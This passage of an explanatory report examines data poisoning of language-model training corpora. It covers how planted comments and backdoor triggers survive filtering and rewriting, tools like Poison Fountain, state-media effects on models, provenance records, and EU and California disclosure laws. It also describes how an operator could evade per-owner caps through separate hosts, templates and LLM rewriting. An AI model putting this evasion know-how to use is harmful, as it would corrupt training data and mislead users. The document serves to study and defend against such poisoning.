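The researchers compare this 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 team's data. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. The estimate also treats every page with comments as open to strangers, but in the researchers' own survey, fewer than a quarter of such pages let people comment without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and moderators would presumably delete some of the comments. The researchers estimate that someone would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor.

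Adding document-level deduplication made no difference to the estimate, which is unsurprising because the articles above the comments differ. Two 1,000-word pages with the same 38-word comment share only 34 of about 1,960 five-word sequences, a Jaccard similarity below 0.02.

Source caps fail for a related reason. The comment spreads over websites that belong to unrelated, honest people, and a cap counts each page against the website's owner, not whoever wrote the comment. Suppose the operator in the invented corpus abandons its 40 web domains and instead gets one comment onto each of the 40 unrelated sites. In reality few of them would accept it, but the extreme case shows how each rule behaves. The corpus now holds 100 documents, 40 of which carry the operator's claim.

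| Rule | Weight of pages with the claim | Archive's weight | Share of pages with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or document-level deduplication | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Cap of 3 per web domain | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| Cap of 3 per owner | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| Independence weighting by owner | 40 | 8.7 | 82% |

Caps and independence weights more than double the share of pages with the claim, because they reduce the archive's contribution but not that of the forty sites, which are small and independent. Perfect records of who owns each website would not help. The share of pages overstates how much text the operator supplies, since a 38-word comment makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page.

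Counting origins could work if the developer separated the comments from the article and credited each comment to its writer. Dropping all comments would be simpler, but it would also delete the rare knowledge that people share in them. The researchers also examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the archived copies almost always contain only an empty frame.

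### What filters and rewriting leave in

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quality filters remove planted text, using tools that opponents of AI already run on the web. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The team ran the output of these and similar tools through its own reproductions of public filtering pipelines.

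The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. The team checked a sample of the generated code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the documents, and in 65.2% of those that survived filtering. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl's archives.

The 93.6% survival rate applies only if somebody uploads the code to a repository, because StarCoder2's developers drew on repositories, whereas Common Crawl had archived the Nepenthes pages. Survival also depends on the type of text and the pipeline. Poison Fountain's prose survived at 50.8% under C4's rules, 13.0% under FineWeb's and 0.1% under DCLM's. Zhang and colleagues found that the pipelines removed this prose because of its format and never because of its errors. A classifier for educational value scored it slightly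 higher than real FineWeb pages.

The amounts in circulation are still small. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl archived 704 pages from three websites that served such output, all run by the tools' own developers. Two 2025 crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. Zhang and colleagues also searched the released FineWeb corpus for these pages and found one, about as many as expected at a survival rate of 3.0%.

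Poison Fountain is the closest example of one origin behind many sources. It generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different, so deduplication would have removed none. Another developer's maze reused text, and its 179 archived pages contained only 55 distinct documents. A cap per web domain would limit both as long as each runs on a single website. But if hundreds of unrelated site owners served Poison Fountain's output, neither the wording nor the ownership would connect the documents. This has not visibly happened yet, and the one independent deployment the team checked did not appear in Common Crawl's index.

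Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. The study that produced the comment estimate also tested whether planted text survives this step. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked between 257 and 310 documents for each type of text.

| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
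|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase for a backdoor that produces harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting removes most triggers but keeps about two thirds of the claims. It probably also makes the remaining claims harder to trace, because the method that found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX would miss many rewritten copies.

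### Effects on trained models

These counts don't show that coordinated text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested the effect by continuing the training of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They used three sets of Chinese documents, consisting of government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random CulturaX documents that belonged to neither group. After each round of training, they gave the model standard post-training in English and then asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics.

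After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. All three training sets had this effect, but it was strongest with the scripted articles, so the Chinese language and the news topics can't fully explain it. When asked in Chinese, the original model described China as autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democracy, while a model trained on as many random web documents still described it as autocratic. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

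The experiment is better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in commercial models. It concentrated the articles in one block near the end of training, whereas a commercial training mixture would scatter them among text in many languages. Even in the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched documents made up only 1.64% of the total.

The comment study instead trained models from scratch, with the planted text mixed in from the start. Each test comment favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The study measured how often a model gave a new statement favouring that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. The table gives averages for three pairs of companies.

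| Model size and stage | No planted text | 0.001% of tokens planted | 0.1% of tokens planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before post-training | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before post-training | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

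Before post-training, even the smallest share tested, 0.001% of tokens, shifted the larger model by 11 percentage points. The same share had much less effect on the smaller model, perhaps because the absolute amount also matters. At about 40 training tokens per parameter, 0.001% is roughly 26,000 planted tokens for the smaller model and 520,000 for the larger. If 0.13% of documents carried a 50-token comment and the average document had 1,000 tokens, the comments would make up 0.0065% of the tokens, which is within the range tested.

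Post-training on clean data removed most of the effect in the larger model, but not in the experiment with Chinese news. This may be because Waight and colleagues used English post-training and then asked questions in Chinese, but the models, amounts of text and measurements also differed. Neither team tested a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose it about half the time. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to more than 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less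 free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Both patterns are consistent with state media having shaped the training data, but other differences between the languages could contribute, and the comparison between countries is correlational.

The Chinese articles may not have been meant to influence models. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, an article about the research, co-author Margaret Roberts cautions that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. Text that the state wrote for newspaper readers apparently spread widely enough to get past deduplication, and would have passed most per-website caps, without anyone trying to evade either.

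## Whether a document's origin can be established at web scale

In the invented corpus, a cap per owner reduced the operator's share from 67% to 6.5%, and independence weighting reduced it to 3.9%. Both calculations assumed that the developer knew which documents belonged together. On the real web, a developer has to infer this for billions of documents from what the crawler recorded and from clues that website owners left behind.

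### What a provenance record can prove

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the minimum record for each part of a corpus include its sources, collection method, licence and any restrictions, deduplication and filtering rules, and the dataset version used in training. Idahl and colleagues kept more detailed records for their collection from German academic websites. For each distinct web-page text, they recorded the addresses where the crawler found it, the capture times, a content hash, and links to other versions from the same address.

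| Field | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Which website served the text | Who runs the website, and whether the text first appeared there |
| Capture time | That the text was online by then | When someone wrote it, and which website had it first |
| Content hash | That the text is the same as when the hash was recorded | Who wrote or commissioned it |
| Licence | The terms that came with the text | Whether the person who set those terms had the right to |
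| Processing steps | How the developer turned a page into a document | Anything that happened before the crawl |

Exact deduplication commonly uses content hashes, and a matching hash is very strong evidence that the text is unchanged. But it can't show who directed the text, because identical copies of an article on forty websites have the same hash, whoever runs the sites.

The result also depends on what the developer hashes. Idahl and colleagues first removed identical PDF files, which left 15.0 million. After extracting the text, they found another 2.4 million documents whose text was identical to a different file's, all of which a hash of the file alone would have counted as distinct.

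Capture times can be misleading evidence of who copied whom, because a crawler may save a reprint on a busy news site before reaching the small site that published the original.

Complete records of origin are possible in small corpora. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes 934 training documents that a language model wrote from scientific papers. Each has a record of which model wrote it and when, along with the source paper's address and licence. The developers could record all this because they commissioned every document.

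A developer can also make a large training run fully traceable without learning who wrote the text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on a mix of about 450 billion tokens from public datasets. A single random seed determines the order of the text, so an outsider can reconstruct exactly what the model was trained on. If the invented corpus were part of such a run, an auditor could confirm that the training data included 200 documents from 40 web domains and still not know that one operator was behind them.

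### How much of the record is missing

Many corpora do not even record each document's web address. Two of the five parts of CulturaX, the multilingual corpus in which Waight and colleagues searched for state-written text, have no reliable addresses. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* therefore bases its website statistics on 141.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents, or 74%. If a developer capped each web domain at 1,000 documents, treating the other 48.4 million as one source would delete almost all of them, while treating each as its own source would leave them without any limit.

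The best-known attempt to fill such gaps is the Data Provenance Initiative, in which legal and AI experts trace where popular datasets came from. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered the sources, licences and lineage of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the work to speech and video.

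Between those two audits, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Initiative examined robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may fetch, on 14,000 domains that supply C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens in those corpora, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

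These restrictions also change whose text remains available. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites research in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects the restrictions may therefore end up with a larger share of text from coordinated publishers.

The most recent audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria. Most releases stated how much data they had used, but only three met the criterion for describing its make-up by category, and only two met the criterion for language. Some others gave partial figures, which did not count. None of the 27 releases that published a model's weights without its training data and code met the category criterion.

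Documentation doesn't reliably improve with newer models. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the documentation score fell 11 times and rose six times. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and the share of training that each supplied. Later Llama reports gave no equivalent breakdown, so readers can't use them to calculate the share supplied by any source or owner.

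### How investigators link websites to one operator

When the records do not name an owner, investigators compare the websites themselves. In its February 2024 reports on the Portal Kombat network, VIGINUM found that the network's Pravda websites addressed readers in different countries but shared an IP address hosted in Russia. The sites also had the same page structure, graphics and outgoing links. They published very little of their own, and mostly reposted material from Russian news agencies, official websites and pro-Russian Telegram channels. VIGINUM later traced the network to a web design company in Crimea.

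Publication times and volume can also be clues. Websites that post the same items in the same order within minutes of one another probably run on one automated system. *TildeOpen LLM* cites later investigations that put the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is an average of about 52 articles a day for each of 190 websites, far more than a small newsroom could write.

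None of these clues is conclusive alone, since a commercial server may host thousands of unrelated websites. An investigator can combine them by starting with the odds that two websites have the same operator, and multiplying by how much more likely each clue is if they do:

odds after the clues = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

Suppose the starting odds that two websites have the same operator are one to a million. A shared server is 100 times as likely if they do than if they don't, a shared template 50 times, and matching publication times 1,000 times. Multiplying these together gives odds of five to one that the operator is the same, but this is valid only if the clues are independent. If a hosting company supplies the template along with the server, counting both is the same error as counting two copies of a report as two sources. The template then adds nothing, and the odds are ten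 to one against.

Human investigators can look into such explanations before they name anyone. They can also spend months on one network, whereas a developer would need a program that makes this judgement for every website in a crawl.

### What an automated version would get wrong

Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million registered web domains, which form about 550 trillion pairs. If a program linked only one unrelated pair in a billion, it would create about 550,000 false links. If it then grouped linked websites into clusters, one false link between two newspapers would also join everything linked to either of them.

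Newspapers are among the sources most likely to be wrongly judged to depend on one another. Those that subscribe to the same news agency publish identical text at almost the same time, often with the same publishing software. They also repeat the agency's mistakes, so copy detection based on shared errors would link them too. The link is correct for the agency's reports, which have a single origin, but wrong for the newspapers' own reporting. A developer would therefore have to estimate dependence for each article or passage, because a single estimate for a whole website would be wrong for much of what it publishes.

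Technical features that websites share often come from a common supplier. *Who sets the consent signal?* notes that a site's robots.txt file may come from the platform its owner chose or from a setting the owner switched on. It cites an estimate that website software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files. Unconnected owners can therefore have identical files.

People in the same community also share wording without anyone coordinating them. Members of a church quote the same scripture, patients describe an illness in the words of the same leaflet, and campaigners repeat a slogan because they agree with it. These texts are not fully independent, but their writers are separate people who could have written something else. The matches with state-written Chinese text are ambiguous in the same way, since official phrases also enter everyday language.

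Anonymous writers may be the hardest case. Someone who exposes an employer's fraud, or criticises a government that jails its critics, has good reason to register a website through a privacy service and use a large, impersonal host. An operator who wants to hide that they own several websites does the same. If a developer assigns all websites without a verified owner to a single "unknown" owner, a cap of three documents per owner allows only three from all anonymous writers combined. If the developer instead assumes that each such website has a different owner, the operator avoids the cap by staying anonymous.

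Even a careful list of owners contains errors and goes out of date. Li and colleagues began with an existing database of state media outlets, had a language model suggest web addresses for them, and checked every address by hand, which was feasible for 640 outlets. But they applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, and outlets that had moved to a new web domain were probably undercounted in older crawls.

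Reclassifying one owner can change the labels of millions of pages. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to government-controlled. This changed the labels of about 9 million English pages in the collection, including pages that were years old. With the new labels, the controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but with the 2022 labels it would have risen from 33% to 82%.

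The table shows how linking errors would affect a cap of three documents per owner in the invented corpus. In the last two rows, the developer wrongly treats some or all of the forty unrelated sites as belonging to one owner.

| Operator's domains correctly linked | Unrelated sites wrongly merged | Operator's documents | Archive's documents | Other sites' documents | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
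| 0 of 40 | 0 | 120 | 3 | 40 | 74% |
| 20 of 40 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 40 | 59% |
| 36 of 40 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 40 | 26% |
| 40 of 40 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 6.5% |
| 40 of 40 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 10% |
| 40 of 40 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |

If the system fails to link four of an operator's domains, each gets its own allowance and the operator's share quadruples. False links also help the operator, because they remove other people's documents. An operator can make detection harder by using different hosts and templates and by having a language model rewrite each article. An honest newspaper group has no reason to do this, so over time an automated system might catch more innocent publishers and fewer coordinated ones.

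### A developer that acted on dependence

Developers can also act on dependence between sources without identifying their owners, if they know that something has pushed many writers towards the same view. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, its model for 34 European languages. The company examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and removed sources it considered unsafe or of poor quality. It also used public and custom blocklists covering the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and websites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted.

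They still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

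*TildeOpen LLM* justifies the deletion by citing the conditions under which people write. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 made it dangerous to dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Agreement among Russian websites on these subjects therefore partly reflects what the law permits. For independence weighting, this means the writers' errors are highly correlated even if the writers have never met. With a correlation of 0.5, a million such documents would count as two independent ones, so deleting them removes only slightly more weight than strict weighting would.

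But deletion also removes content the documents did not share. The clusters depend on subject, so an exile's essay against the war could be deleted along with a ministry's press release, as could a family history or a local museum's page. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

One objection is that this is a political judgement, because someone at the company decided which country's text needed special treatment and which subjects were suspect, and the model's users had no say. TildeOpen's developers did not filter Serbian by subject, and they say that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views on these subjects. But Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 7.0% of the Latin-script Serbian pages in FineWeb2, almost all from government-controlled outlets, compared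 with 1.0% of the Russian pages.

The developers reply that excluding sanctioned outlets was a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. This answers only part of the objection. The sanctions they cite prohibit broadcasting and distribution, which may or may not cover training a model, and no law required them to delete documents by subject. They justify that deletion by arguing that the Russian state had already filtered the text, so keeping it would have passed on the state's selection. This argument is serious because it depends on whether the law punishes one side of a debate, which outsiders can check, and not on whether the developer agrees with the documents. It could also explain why Serbian was treated differently, since state ownership of large outlets does not stop others from disagreeing. To apply the criterion consistently, though, a developer would have to examine the law and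 its enforcement in every country that supplies much text, and *TildeOpen LLM* does so only for Russia.

Nobody has measured whether the filtering worked. The developers did not train a comparison model without it or test the finished model for political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. That audit is weak support for filtering training data, because a chatbot with web search can find such claims without having trained on them.

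### What the law requires developers to disclose

Outsiders could look for coordinated sources themselves if developers published where their text came from. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when it took effect.

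In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has continued this work since enforcement began and lists 80 summaries. It also notes reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance, and that providers risk fines.

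Providers use the template to report the crawler names, collection period and web domains for text they scraped from the web. The domain list must cover "the top 10% of all domain names" by amount of content scraped, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Small and medium-sized companies can limit the list to the top 5% or 1,000 domains, according to a summary on Mondaq.

A provider that uses public datasets can name the datasets instead. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of the Apertus models, names FineWeb2 and many other datasets but lists no web domains. Outsiders can still count the domains because the Apertus training data is open. If a provider filtered a public dataset in secret, outsiders could not tell from the dataset's name which websites remained.

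According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

California's law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is less specific. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. But the law does not require a list of web domains, and a dataset's owner rarely owns the websites in it.

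xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has challenged the law as unconstitutional. In early March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend it while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the court found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy organisation that supports the law, expected a decision from the appeals court later in 2026.

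Neither law would reveal common ownership directly. In the invented corpus, a list of the top 10% of the 81 web domains would contain eight names: the archive and seven of the operator's 40 domains. Nothing in the list would connect those seven. Wettig and colleagues counted about 14.7 million web domains in a sample of a real web crawl, so the same list for that sample would contain nearly 1.5 million names and would not identify their owners either.

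Such a list would still give investigators a starting point. They could check it against known networks, then test the remaining names for shared servers, templates and publication times. But a network that spreads its text over many small websites could stay below the cut-off, especially on the shorter lists that smaller companies may publish.
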